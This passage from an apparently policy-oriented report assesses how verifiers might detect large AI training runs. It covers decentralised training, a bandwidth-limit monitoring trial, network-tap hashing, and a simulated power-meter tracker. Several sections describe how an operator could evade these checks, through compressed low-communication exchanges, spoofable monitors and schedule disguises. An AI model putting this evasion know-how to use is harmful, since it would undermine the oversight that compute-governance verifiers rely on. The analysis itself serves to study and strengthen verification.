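Lidin and colleagues compared the model with two others of similar size trained in ordinary clusters. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

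| | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 (65B) | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 on MMLU, not far above the 25 expected from guessing, so Covenant-72B is a big advance on earlier internet runs. The comparison with the centrally trained models is looser because the data and training recipes differ, and LLaMA-2 dates from 2023. Covenant-72B's lead on MMLU also depends on the last 14 billion tokens or so, which were selected for higher quality and raised its score from 62.5 to 67.1. The results support the claim that training over the internet can produce a model about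 as good as one would expect from its compute, though the leading developers passed that level years ago.

### INTELLECT-1, DiLoCoX and Pluralis

INTELLECT-1 made this approach widely known. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes training a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens, with up to 14 nodes running at a time. The nodes were on three continents and came from 30 compute providers. The run used DiLoCo with 8-bit updates. At its busiest, exchanges took 8.3 minutes on average, compared with 70 seconds for Covenant-72B, a model seven times larger.

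DiLoCoX-107B has more weights than either, but its training run was much smaller. In *DiLoCoX*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used 160 GPUs and software that slowed the connections between them to 1 gigabit per second to imitate a poor network. They trained for 4,000 steps on WikiText-103, a small research dataset, and do not give a token total. At their speed of 3,728 tokens per second, Covenant-72B's 1.1 trillion tokens would have taken more than nine years. They call the drop in quality negligible, but the final loss was 4.20, against 3.90 for ordinary training (a perplexity of about 67 against 49). The experiment shows that software can split a model of this size over slow links and train it 357 times faster than the standard method on the same links, but it did not produce a usable model.

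Pluralis, a company that trains models with volunteers, went furthest in using ordinary hardware. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Pluralis-8B, which has 8.6 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens over 40 days in May and June 2026. Contributors supplied 330 nodes, about 60 at any time, and more than half of these were gaming cards (Nvidia's RTX 4090 and 5090). Such cards have too little memory for the whole model, so Pluralis cut it into seven stages and gave each machine one. Programs called trainers send each piece of text through one machine per stage, then back again for the backward pass, with the messages compressed a hundredfold. Machines that hold the same stage average 5 per cent of their weights every 20 steps.

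The system processed 63 per cent as many tokens per unit of computing power as a cluster of H100s. When many contributors left at once around step 40,000, the loss recovered within a few thousand steps. The loss was slightly higher than in a reference run on a normal cluster, though the reference run covered only 27,000 of the 60,000 steps.

Pluralis has since trained a larger model on far less data. Its *What is Agora?* lists a 13-billion-weight run from September 2026 and describes it as a systems test.

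| Run | Weights | Tokens | Network | Training compute (FLOP) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Internet, approved participants | 6 × 10²² | Developers' paper, public model |
| DiLoCoX-107B | 107 billion | Not given (4,000 steps) | Slow network imitated in software | Unknown | Developers' paper |
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | Internet, open to anyone | 4.8 × 10²³ | Developers' paper, public model |
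| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | Internet, open to anyone | 3.1 × 10²² | Developers' paper |
| Pluralis-13B | 13 billion | 62 billion | Internet | 5 × 10²¹ | Company web page |

Outsiders can download INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B and test their performance, but they mostly have to trust the developers' figures for token counts, running times and numbers of participants.

### A thousandfold gap

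Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, roughly a thousand times as much as Covenant-72B. The gap between Covenant-72B and today's frontier models is probably wider, since the largest developers have had more than a year to train bigger models.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers whether the gap could close. Its answer on the technical side is mostly yes. Developers have not yet combined all the available ways to save bandwidth, and larger models are in one respect easier to split into stages, because doubling a model's width doubles the traffic between stages but quadruples the computing within them. However, going from one DiLoCo island to eight wastes about a third of the compute, and if that trend continued, a run with 10,000 islands would need six times the FLOP of a centralised one.

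The harder problem is finding enough chips. Epoch AI estimates that the largest decentralised runs have grown 20-fold a year since 2020 and frontier runs about 5-fold, and that decentralised training would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held. To judge how long the faster trend could last, it looks at two existing networks:

- Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at its peak. A hundred days at that rate would give about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 40 times Covenant-72B.
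- Bitcoin miners have equipment worth around $30 billion. The same money would buy a gigawatt of AI data centres, enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

From these, Epoch AI infers that decentralised networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger and that their fast growth might last three to six years. It does not expect them to reach the frontier this decade. The top of the range assumes that AI training can attract as much investment as Bitcoin. Growth may already have slowed. Covenant-72B used eight times the compute of INTELLECT-1, and the two papers appeared fifteen months apart, so compute grew about fivefold a year, no faster than at the frontier. Two runs are weak evidence for a trend, but neither of the later Pluralis runs was larger.

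But decentralised training could exceed a treaty limit long before it catches up. A run on the scale of Folding@home would be 20 times the strictest proposed limit.

### What changes for a verifier

Each participant in a run like Covenant-72B owns only a small part of it. Covenant-72B's compute, divided among at least 70 peers, averages at most 7 × 10²¹ FLOP each, below even the 10²² monitoring threshold. If the law required owners to report only what their own chips had done, many might have nothing to report.

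The duty could fall on the organiser instead, because these runs still have one. Avraham and colleagues write that their run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". Pluralis ran the first and last stages, which made up 30 per cent of the pooled computing power. It also handled weight averaging and ran a central service that admitted new machines. Covenant AI's peers depended on the validator and on storage from the internet company Cloudflare. An inspector could ask any of these for records. But Pluralis could not log in to a contributor's machine to confirm what it was doing. It relied on measurements that machines sent in and notices they posted to one another, so even a fully cooperative organiser could not have let an inspector into the places where most of the contributors' chips were.

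The list of places also keeps changing. Pluralis counted 669 arrivals and 607 departures, including some machines that left and came back. On a typical day, an inspector would have found about a fifth of all the nodes that took part in the run.

The evidence available at a single host depends on the training method. Covenant-72B's peers all trained for 20 minutes and then paused to exchange updates, and a verifier might recognise this pattern after seeing it at several sites. Each peer sent an average of only 1.6 megabytes a second, close to the 1.4 in the earlier inference example, but received up to 30. A Pluralis contributor held four of the model's 32 layers and processed text whenever a trainer sent some, so there is less reason to expect its power use to follow a regular cycle.

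Some contributors to a training run may only be running inference. In *INTELLECT-2* (2025), Prime Intellect reports improving an existing 32-billion-weight model through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that score well. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 nodes took part, and those producing attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the weights. Producing attempts is inference, so a detector could classify those chips correctly and still miss that they were contributing to a training run.

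## A trial of bandwidth limits that included low-communication training

A verifier could try to make training impractical rather than recognise it from outside. If each small group of chips is allowed to exchange very little data with the outside world, it can still answer users' questions but will struggle to train a model with other groups. The limit works the same way whether those groups are in the same data centre or on another continent, which makes it attractive against training runs spread over many sites. But an operator who wanted to train under such a limit would naturally turn to low-communication methods, so a fair test has to include one. Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran such a test in July 2026 on a prototype with four chips.

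### How a limit would separate training from inference

The idea goes back to a 2024 proposal by Kulp and colleagues for a "fixed set", a small number of chips with fast links to one another and no easy way to connect to others. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips whose outside link can carry text in and out but not gradients. They thought this approach especially promising because it requires no access to the operator's code and only minor changes to existing technology.

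The group must be large enough to hold a complete copy of the model it serves, because chips that share a copy exchange a lot of data for every word they produce. But a limit on outside traffic does not stop training inside the group. If 16 H100s can perform 10²² FLOP in a week, 128 of them would reach 10²⁴, the threshold of the strictest proposed ban, in about 88 days without sending anything out. They would need 24 years to reach 10²⁶. A treaty with a very low threshold would therefore need smaller groups or a second method for checking what happens inside them.

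Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a protocol with three steps:

1. The two sides agree on a limit. The verifier suggests a default of 1 to 10 megabits per second (0.125 to 1.25 megabytes) between nodes, a node being one server. An operator who can show that its inference needs more may negotiate a higher one.
2. The operator installs the verifier's monitoring program on every node. It vouches that the program covers all the links between nodes and that nobody has altered the readings. In the weakest version the verifier takes the operator's word for this, and in a stronger one security hardware signs the readings.
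3. The verifier checks the record, either on a live dashboard or in periodic reports. If traffic between every pair of nodes has stayed below the limit, the operator has complied.

The monitor counts bytes and packets without reading them, so it reveals little about customers or models. An operator could adopt it before any law required it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a simple version would take an engineering team a couple of person-weeks to install.

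### Two servers and one DiLoCo run

The trial used two servers from Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, which are older than the H100. A single Ethernet link of 100 gigabits (12.5 gigabytes) per second connected the servers. The monitor took a reading every 15 seconds, and the charts plot five-minute averages.

For the forbidden activity, the researchers trained Meta's 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model on web text for 400 steps. They also trained a smaller mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only part of the network. Each chip stored a share of the weights and fetched the rest as needed, so the link carried weights as well as gradients at every step. The permitted activity was answering text requests with a 70-billion-weight model and generating images and five-second videos.

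Both training runs averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the servers, although one chart shows a figure nearer 1. Text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes a second, at least 100,000 times less. The researchers used these charts to choose two alerts, one for traffic above 1 megabyte a second and one for more than 2 gigabytes in an hour. Once the models had loaded, the inference runs stayed below the rate alert and the training runs went far above it. Of the inference runs, image generation came closest to the rate alert, peaking at about 700 kilobytes a second with one request every two seconds. Video generation needed more computing per request, so its bursts of traffic were further apart.

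They then trained the 8-billion-weight model with DiLoCo. Each server trained separately and exchanged weight changes with the other every 500 steps (*H* = 500). Total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The link was idle most of the time, with occasional spikes of 0.15 to 0.20 gigabytes a second. These spikes are at least 150 times the rate alert's threshold, and because the figures are averages, the actual bursts were probably shorter and faster.

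The volume of traffic would also have revealed the run. At 2 gigabytes a second, 10 terabytes take about 83 minutes to transfer. If the DiLoCo run lasted about as long, it averaged about 20 megabytes a second, so even a monitor that recorded only hourly totals would have detected it easily.

This result shows that the standard form of DiLoCo does not automatically stay below a bandwidth limit, but the trial tested only one setting of a basic implementation. Traffic fell about a hundredfold, whereas exchanging data every 500 steps should cut it at least 500-fold if both runs had the same number of steps. A more efficient implementation would presumably have produced less traffic.

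### What happens at other settings

The average traffic of a low-communication run depends on two quantities:

average rate = bytes per exchange / time between exchanges

At two bytes per weight, an 8-billion-weight model comes to 16 gigabytes. An exchange of that size once an hour averages

16 × 10⁹ bytes / 3,600 seconds = 4.4 megabytes a second

which is over four times the rate alert. If the islands compressed their updates a hundredfold, less than Covenant AI managed with its 72-billion-weight model, the average would be 44 kilobytes a second. The following table sets these two examples beside the inference figures. Measured and estimated rates come from Sarbakysh and Moskvin, and the hourly totals assume that each rate lasts for the whole hour.

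| Traffic in or out of a group | Average rate | Total in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Text inference (measured) | 10 KB/s | 0.04 GB |
| 16 GB exchange once an hour, compressed hundredfold | 44 KB/s | 0.16 GB |
| Image generation at its peak (measured) | 700 KB/s | 2.5 GB |
| **Alert levels in the trial** | **1 MB/s** | **2 GB** |
| Inference on 72 GPUs (estimated) | 1.4 MB/s | 5 GB |
| 16 GB exchange once an hour, uncompressed | 4.4 MB/s | 16 GB |

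On these averages, the compressed exchange would stay below both alert thresholds. A verifier who lowered the thresholds enough to catch it would also flag image generation. The estimate for a 72-GPU inference unit is above both thresholds and slightly above the top of the protocol's default range. Racks of that size would therefore need higher thresholds, which would leave more bandwidth for undetected training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin do say their thresholds are specific to their models and cluster.

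The monitor's averaging period can also affect whether an exchange triggers the rate alert. A compressed exchange of 160 megabytes that crosses the link within one 15-second reading registers as about 11 megabytes a second, well above the alert threshold. Averaged over five minutes, the same exchange registers as 0.5 megabytes a second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin found volume alerts more reliable than alerts on momentary rates, which are noisy, but an exchange of this size is well within their hourly volume limit. A shorter averaging period would also reveal little more about Decoupled DiLoCo, because its traffic is steady.

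Training a larger model produces more traffic, which makes it easier to detect up to a point. DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion weights come to 1.34 terabytes, so an hourly exchange would average 373 megabytes a second uncompressed, or 3.7 megabytes a second with hundredfold compression. Both rates exceed the trial's alert threshold. But an island able to train such a model would need far more than two chips, and a verifier would have to allow a group of that size more traffic for inference. Detection therefore depends on the ratio of training traffic to inference traffic for the same group of chips, which the trial measured for groups of two.

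Most of the multi-site runs that developers have described would have set off the rate alert. INTELLECT-1 exchanged about 10 gigabytes every 38 minutes, an average of 4 megabytes a second. Covenant-72B's participants received up to 30 megabytes a second, and Google's links between regions carried at least 250. These developers wanted to save time and money, and they had little reason to reduce traffic further once the links no longer slowed the run. Their figures are therefore a poor guide to the minimum communication a run needs.

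Besides alerts, which tell a verifier that something has happened, Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest enforcing a hard limit of 1 megabyte a second, which would stop ordinary training from finishing in a reasonable time. Data normally sent at 2 gigabytes a second would take 2,000 times as long to send. They accept that an operator could train for longer, but consider this a minor concern because a reasonable limit would slow training about a hundredfold.

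That argument is much weaker for low-communication training. Under the same hard limit, an hourly exchange of 16 gigabytes would take 4.4 hours. If the chips waited for it, the run would take about five times as long as without the limit. With hundredfold compression, the exchange would take under three minutes and the limit would barely slow the run. The trial tested only an interval of 500 steps, without compression, so it doesn't show whether a model trained this way would be any good. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say they don't know whether a dangerous run would be possible with substantially less traffic.

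### Model loading and false readings

A server has to receive a copy of the model before it can answer requests. The 70-billion-weight model in the trial is about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which would take 39 hours to transfer at 1 megabyte a second. Without an exemption, an honest operator would set off the alert whenever it loaded a new model over a monitored link.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin regard this as a small problem and suggest several solutions. The verifier could look at total traffic over a longer period, or allow infrequent bursts. The weights could also go first to a server that the verifier trusts, which would confirm that the operator may load them. Allowing infrequent bursts seems risky, because DiLoCo also produces infrequent bursts of roughly the size of the model. The direction of traffic would help somewhat in telling the two apart, since loading a model sends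 data one way and a DiLoCo exchange sends it both ways. Checking the weights on a trusted server is probably the best option, but it gives up some of the simplicity that makes a bandwidth limit appealing.

A more serious weakness is that the operator controls the whole measuring system. The monitor is a program on the operator's servers, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable in this implementation". It covers only the main network connection and the internal links where they generated traffic. A complete monitor would also have to cover every other physical connection and the management network. Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran the DiLoCo test themselves and put basic red-teaming high on their list of future work. The trial was also not independent of the people who had proposed the method, because its supervisor, Aaron Scher, co-wrote the 2024 paper that recommended bandwidth limits.

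The trial also provides little evidence about false alarms. A few controlled runs on four chips cannot yield a false-alarm rate per run, let alone per site. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test several ways that AI chips are used in practice. Production systems often spread one copy of a model over dozens of GPUs and use shortcuts such as storing intermediate results for reuse. Developers also use much of their computing power for experiments, which may resemble neither a full training run nor a public chatbot. Some operators use AI chips for other work, such as weather simulation.

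### Reinforcement learning sends different data

In the trial's training runs, the two servers had to exchange gradients, weights or weight changes. INTELLECT-2 showed that in reinforcement learning, most of the computing can go into generating attempts at problems, which is inference. The chips that do this send out text rather than gradients, much as they would when serving a customer, and occasionally receive updated weights.

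The gap between training and inference traffic therefore disappears for most of the chips involved. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues on this basis that communication limits might hardly slow reinforcement learning, but it relies on estimates rather than measured traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also warn that the mechanism may not work for reinforcement learning or for LoRA, which trains only a small fraction of a model's weights and so has much less data to exchange. They leave the analysis of both to future work.

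Testing this would require at least one server that produces attempts and another that adjusts the weights, with the bandwidth limit between them. The researchers would record how often new weights arrived, how large they were and how much text went back, then compare these measurements with those from permitted inference, including an operator's ordinary model updates. New weights travel in one direction, as in a model load, so the result would depend heavily on how the verifier treated loading. A verifier who approved every set of weights in advance would at least notice that the model kept changing, but one who only counted bytes might not.

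### Limiters in hardware and records of content

Some of the prototype's weaknesses arise because it runs in software. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo has built a prototype bandwidth limiter for single trays, the shelves that hold the servers in a rack. It runs on data processing units (DPUs), programmable network processors separate from a server's main processor. A limiter on separate hardware should be harder to tamper with than a program on the operator's server, if the verifier can inspect the device and account for all other cables. Sarbakysh and Moskvin do not mention any test of it against low-communication training.

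Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a more elaborate design that the company has not yet built. It would limit each 72-GPU rack to 125 megabytes per second in each direction, averaged over a minute. That is 125 times the trial's alert threshold, for 36 times as many chips. At this rate, the 16-gigabyte exchange would take about two minutes, so the limit alone would do little to stop hourly exchanges for a model of that size.

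The design would also give each rack enough memory to serve today's largest models but not to train one ten times larger, and a router would send requests to racks at random so that one rack could not easily pass work to another. The design aims to make training models beyond the current frontier uneconomic, and Lucid Computing concedes that it gives weaker guarantees for smaller models. The company estimates that a training run ten times the size of the current frontier would become at least 350 times less efficient, but this figure comes from an AI-generated analysis and deserves little weight until somebody tests it.

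A network tap goes further than a bandwidth limit because it records what crossed the cable as well as how much. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose taps on every information-carrying wire between a cluster and the outside world. Each tap computes a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.

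Cankaya explains in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that the verifier later picks some of the hashes at random and demands the matching data. The operator enters the data into a sealed computing environment on its own premises. There, machines belonging to each side confirm that the data match the hashes and rerun the declared work, and the verifier learns only the result. For example, if the operator claims that a server was answering questions with an approved model, the rerun should produce the same answers.

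Rerunning sampled requests could detect training that compression hides from a bandwidth limit. A compressed weight update may be as small as ordinary inference traffic, but it wouldn't match the declared model's output for the declared request, so a rerun should expose it. The same check could catch reinforcement learning if the model that produced the attempts differed from the declared one. In both cases, the verifier has to sample the right traffic and rerun the requests accurately enough to detect small discrepancies. Cankaya warns that a mismatch could also come from a hardware fault or a software error, so the two sides would need an agreed procedure for investigating mismatches.

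He would put the taps on the links that carry requests and answers, because the links between chips carry far more data, are sensitive to delay, and carry blocks of numbers that mean little without a record of the text the chips were processing. Even the slower links are demanding to monitor. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports bench tests at 400 gigabits a second in which an ordinary server processor kept up with realistic packet sizes, but a DPU reached only about 162 gigabits a second. Using servers would require about one extra server for every link, and data centres are already installing links four times as fast.

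In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya recommends that pilots start with an inference-only demonstration. That would show whether a tap can account for an honest operator's traffic, but not how the system handles training spread over several sites. A tap also records nothing at a site the verifier doesn't know about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), the April version of the proposal by Cankaya and colleagues, puts preventing undeclared computing "fully outside" its scope.

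## A simulated power meter for a whole data centre

A bandwidth limit needs a monitor on every link between groups of chips, and in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's trial that monitor ran on the operator's own servers. A power meter on the building's supply cable would avoid both problems. The verifier could own it, fit it to an existing data centre and seal it against tampering, and one meter would cover every chip behind it. In October 2026 Kimpson and colleagues published a method for finding a large training run in such a meter's readings. They used only simulated data, from one simulated site at a time.

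### Why the rhythm shows, and why it wanders

The once-a-second power cycle of synchronous training is large because the chips change their power draw at the same time. Suppose 10,000 chips each draw 300 watts less while they communicate. If they all communicate at once, the building's load falls by 3 megawatts. If they communicated at random times, most of the changes would cancel, and the total would typically vary by only 30 kilowatts, which is √10,000, or 100, times one chip's swing. Inference on many independent servers is closer to the random case.

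A run's cadence is its number of steps per second, measured in hertz (Hz). A perfectly regular cadence would be easy to find, because all the fluctuation would be at one frequency. But each step finishes only when the slowest chip does, so one slow chip slows the whole run. Kimpson and colleagues cite studies of real clusters in which overheating chips, overloaded processors and congested network links cut speed by tens of per cent for tens of seconds to hours. Over a day, temperature changes shift the speed by another 1 to 2 per cent.

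Their simulation gives step *i* a duration of

*T*ᵢ = 1 / (*f*₀ · *g*ᵢ · (1 + ξᵢ))

Here *f*₀ is the run's basic frequency, between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz. ξᵢ is a random variation of about 10 per cent, drawn anew at each step, which blurs that frequency without shifting it. The slow changes come from *g*ᵢ, which starts at 1. At each step it keeps 98 per cent of its distance from 1 and adds a small random change, so a slowdown typically lasts around 50 steps.

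### Following the rhythm

To follow a moving frequency, Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a technique from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves. Their Viterbi tracker processes five minutes of readings like this:

1. It cuts the record into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. In each frame it measures how strongly the load fluctuates at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, spaced 1/16 Hz apart.
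3. It divides each measurement by the frame's median and takes the logarithm. The result, *L*, is the contrast: how far one frequency stands out from the others at that moment.
4. It looks for the path through the frames, one frequency per frame, that collects the most contrast while moving as little as possible.

The score of the best path is

*V* = (1/*N*) · max [ Σⱼ *L*(*k*ⱼ, *j*) − λ Σⱼ |*k*ⱼ − *k*ⱼ₋₁| ]

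The formula adds up the contrast along the path, subtracts a penalty λ = 1 for every frequency step the path moves between frames, and divides the result by the number of frames *N*. The path's position in frame *j* is *k*ⱼ.

Suppose a run has a contrast of 3 in one frame and then speeds up slightly, so that in the next frame the contrast of 3 is one position higher and the old position has only 0.5. Following the run scores 3 + 3 − 1 = 5 and staying put scores 3 + 0.5 = 3.5, so the path moves. It would not move to a random bright spot five positions away with a contrast of 2, because the move would subtract 5 from the score and the spot would add only 2. The bright spots from inference are scattered, so no slowly moving path passes through many of them.

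The tracker can find the best of 23³⁶ possible paths, about 10⁴⁹, without trying them all. For each frequency in each frame, it keeps only the best path that ends there, which takes fewer than 20,000 comparisons for the whole record. Every record has a best path, so the tracker needs a score threshold. In one example the threshold was about 0.91, and a record of pure inference scored 0.73.

### The simulated data centre

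The training part of the power model comes from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, a study by the engineers Min-Seung Ko and Hao Zhu of how data centres affect the grid. One large training run uses 90 per cent of the AI power, and four smaller training runs and four fine-tuning jobs (which adapt finished models) share the rest. In the permitted case, inference replaces the large run and the small jobs continue. The test therefore checks whether a site that claims to be serving users has given nearly all its power to one training run.

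Kimpson and colleagues simulated 200 five-minute windows of each kind of load and set the threshold so that the tracker wrongly flagged 1 per cent of permitted windows. The tracker detected every training run when the cadence wandered moderately and 96 per cent when it wandered most. A conventional test for a fixed frequency detected 98 per cent of steady runs, but only 59 per cent with slight wandering and 23 per cent with more. The tracker also came within four percentage points of a theoretically optimal detector given the average spectrum of both kinds of load, information a real verifier would not have.

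The 1 per cent false-alarm rate is based on two windows out of 200, so the true rate could easily be two or three times as high. Even at exactly 1 per cent, a verifier who acted on single windows would get almost three false alarms a day at one honest site, because a day contains 288 windows.

The meter can be simple, but it has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent, and with averaging over a full second it fell to 32 per cent, because a reading that covers a whole cycle blends the high and low phases. The two-reading minimum assumes the meter has no anti-alias filter, a common component that removes frequencies too fast for the sampling rate. With a sharp filter, the meter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole band.

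These requirements are modest, but the instruments already in data centres may not meet them. Engineers at Meta report in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* that their monitoring system reads even critical equipment no more than once every three seconds. Chaudhary and colleagues used substation readings taken once per second, which would also be too slow for the tracker. A verifier would probably have to install a faster meter.

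### An operator who tries to hide

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated an operator who knows how the detector works and changes the training schedule to defeat it. They tried eight disguises, one at a time. The tracker still caught at least three-quarters of the windows under seven of them, and usually nearly all. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step was effective, and its strongest form hid 73 per cent of the windows.

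Frontier training lasts for weeks, however, so a verifier can combine many windows. The researchers compared each window's score with those of 5,000 permitted windows to find *p*, roughly the share that scored at least as high, and turned this into a multiplier:

*e* = 1 / (2√*p*)

The simulation multiplied together one factor from each window through the day and raised an alarm when the product passed 1,000. A window with *p* = 0.25 leaves the product unchanged, and one with *p* = 0.01 multiplies it by five. An ordinary run whose windows outscored all 5,000 comparison windows would trigger the alarm after two windows, or ten minutes. If the windows are independent, the method should give at most one false alarm per thousand permitted runs, however long the verifier watches. In the simulation, 3 of 2,000 permitted days produced a false alarm.

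With this test, 13 per cent of the day-long runs under the strongest disguise escaped detection. Observing for longer would not have helped catch most of these, because their windows added no evidence on average. But in an experiment on one A100 chip, a disguised run needed 93 per cent more compute to reach the same quality, or 81 per cent more after the researchers tuned its settings. The extra compute would count towards any treaty limit on FLOP.

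That is good evidence that hiding would be expensive with the disguises the researchers tried. It is weaker evidence about frontier runs, because the experiment's model had 30 million weights, less than a two-thousandth of Covenant-72B's, and the researchers didn't test combinations of disguises.

### Other loads with a rhythm

The tracker detects any regular schedule, whether or not training causes it, so Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that did not train a model, including a non-AI program with a training-like cycle, an oscillating power controller and an inference service whose requests arrived in regular waves. Three classifiers, two of which used the tracker's score among other features, labelled each of the five loads as training at least 97 per cent of the time. The false-alarm rate of 1 per cent therefore applies only to sites without such loads.

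Some ordinary inference might also cause trouble, because a company that runs a model over a large collection of documents, with no user waiting, could repeat the same computation in lockstep for hours. Gravitational-wave researchers deal with a similar problem by listing the known frequencies of their own equipment, and a verifier could make such a list for each data centre. The verifier would need access to the site, and changes in equipment or software could put the list out of date.

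Permitted training is harder to deal with, because the tracker would also detect the rhythm of the smaller runs that most of the proposed treaties would allow, and its score does not show how many FLOP a run has used. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same three researchers, derives an upper limit on how much hidden computing could be consistent with a power record. It concludes that total energy use puts only a weak limit on the amount of computing if the operator is trying to deceive the verifier. A verifier who wanted to add up compute across several sites would therefore need another source for the numbers, even if the tracker had worked at every site.

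### Smoothing for the sake of the grid

Honest operators have reasons to remove the signal. In Ko and Zhu's grid simulations, smoothing the load at the data centre worked much better than adding damping at the generators. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) lists three ways to smooth the load: in software, in the chips and with energy storage in the racks. It also mentions connection rules that limit how much a site's demand may oscillate.

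Such rules may soon be binding in North America. According to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid*, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, has warned of extreme power fluctuations from AI training. It plans to write standards for large loads by the end of the year, and they could take effect in 2027 if the federal energy regulator approves them.

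The right place for a verifier's meter depends on the kind of smoothing. Storage smooths the power between the chips and the grid. *EasyRider* describes a rack-level power supply that spreads changes lasting milliseconds over thirty seconds or more, so very little of a one-second cycle would reach the grid. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026), in *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI*, tested a smaller prototype on a real training load. It can buffer up to 10 kilowatts, its parts cost $3,500, and it needs no software changes.

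If the storage serves a whole building or a row of racks, the verifier can put a second meter between the storage and the chips. A meter on the storage would also work, since a battery that cancels the training rhythm must charge and discharge in that rhythm. If the storage is inside the racks, as in these two designs, one meter for the whole building would no longer be enough. Kimpson and colleagues accept that the meter would then have to be closer to the chips than their method assumes.

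Software smoothing changes how much power the chips themselves draw, so moving the meter doesn't avoid its effect. Meta's engineers removed the visible pulses by keeping the chips busy with meaningless calculations whenever the training job paused, which reduced performance by less than 3 per cent.

The tracker might still work here. One of the eight simulated disguises also filled in the pauses, and the tracker found every run, presumably because small differences between steps remained. A rhythm too faint to see on a chart might be strong enough to track. Nobody has published the tracker's score on a real cluster with and without smoothing, though Meta or another large operator could probably work it out from a day of sufficiently frequent power readings.

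### What the simulation leaves out

Kimpson and colleagues state that they did not test runs that abandon synchronous iteration or runs whose cadence lies outside the searched band of 0.3 to 1.7 Hz, and that they did not measure a real facility with many chips. One of their extra simulations is labelled "asynchronous", but it models a single run whose cycle drifts and slips, rather than several groups of chips working independently, as in Decoupled DiLoCo. The three classifiers detected between 47 and 100 per cent of that run's windows.

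The band covers only steps that last between 0.6 and 3.3 seconds. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) gives a range of 0.05 to 1 Hz for the swings of large training jobs, which includes cycles as long as 20 seconds. The steps in Epoch AI's hypothetical 10-gigawatt run last almost five seconds, and those of Covenant-72B averaged 40 seconds. An honest developer's run could therefore fall below the band just because the model or the batches are large.

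The verifier can search for slower cycles by using longer frames. The present method fits 16 one-second cycles into each frame. Each frame would have to last 160 seconds to fit the same number of ten-second cycles, and 36 overlapping frames would take about 50 minutes. That would be a small delay for a run lasting weeks, but the detection and false-alarm rates would have to be recalculated.

Some of the simulated data are also better supported than others. Ko and Zhu took their figures for training from published measurements, and researchers at Meta and Amazon's cloud division told them that the results matched their experience. Ko and Zhu could not compare the model with readings from a real facility, because those are proprietary. They call the 90 per cent share for one large run "an educated estimate". In their model, power falls by an average of 30 per cent during communication, and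 a cluster whose power fell by less would be harder to detect.

The inference model is less well supported, because Kimpson and colleagues had to write it themselves and have not checked it against measurements. They deliberately made inference noisy enough to fluctuate more than training within the searched band, which should make the test harder. But the false-alarm rate depends on how regular real inference is, which a noisy model with no regular pattern cannot show.

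### Several islands, several rhythms

Nobody has tested the tracker on a run spread over several sites, so what follows is inference from the simulation and from how DiLoCo works.

A large DiLoCo island's power draw should still follow a regular pattern, but that pattern need not match those of other islands. *PowerScale* (2026), a design for training at sites with spare electricity, relies on each site computing independently and synchronising only occasionally. In *OpenDiLoCo* (2024), an early open-source version of the method, workers with the same type of GPU took slightly different times to complete 500 steps, so the fastest had to wait.

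Very small differences in speed are enough to put islands out of step. If one island runs 0.1 per cent faster than another, it is half a step ahead after 500 steps, so one computes while the other communicates. The random variation in the simulation would separate them sooner, because with 10 per cent variation at each step, two islands would typically be a whole step apart after about 50 steps. Ordinary DiLoCo restarts the islands together after each exchange, so they might be in step briefly at the start of every round and then drift apart.

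This matters if a verifier adds the sites' readings together, or measures them at a shared point on the grid. Let each of *k* equal sites have a swing of size *a*. The combined swing is then

in step: *k* × *a*
out of step: about √*k* × *a*

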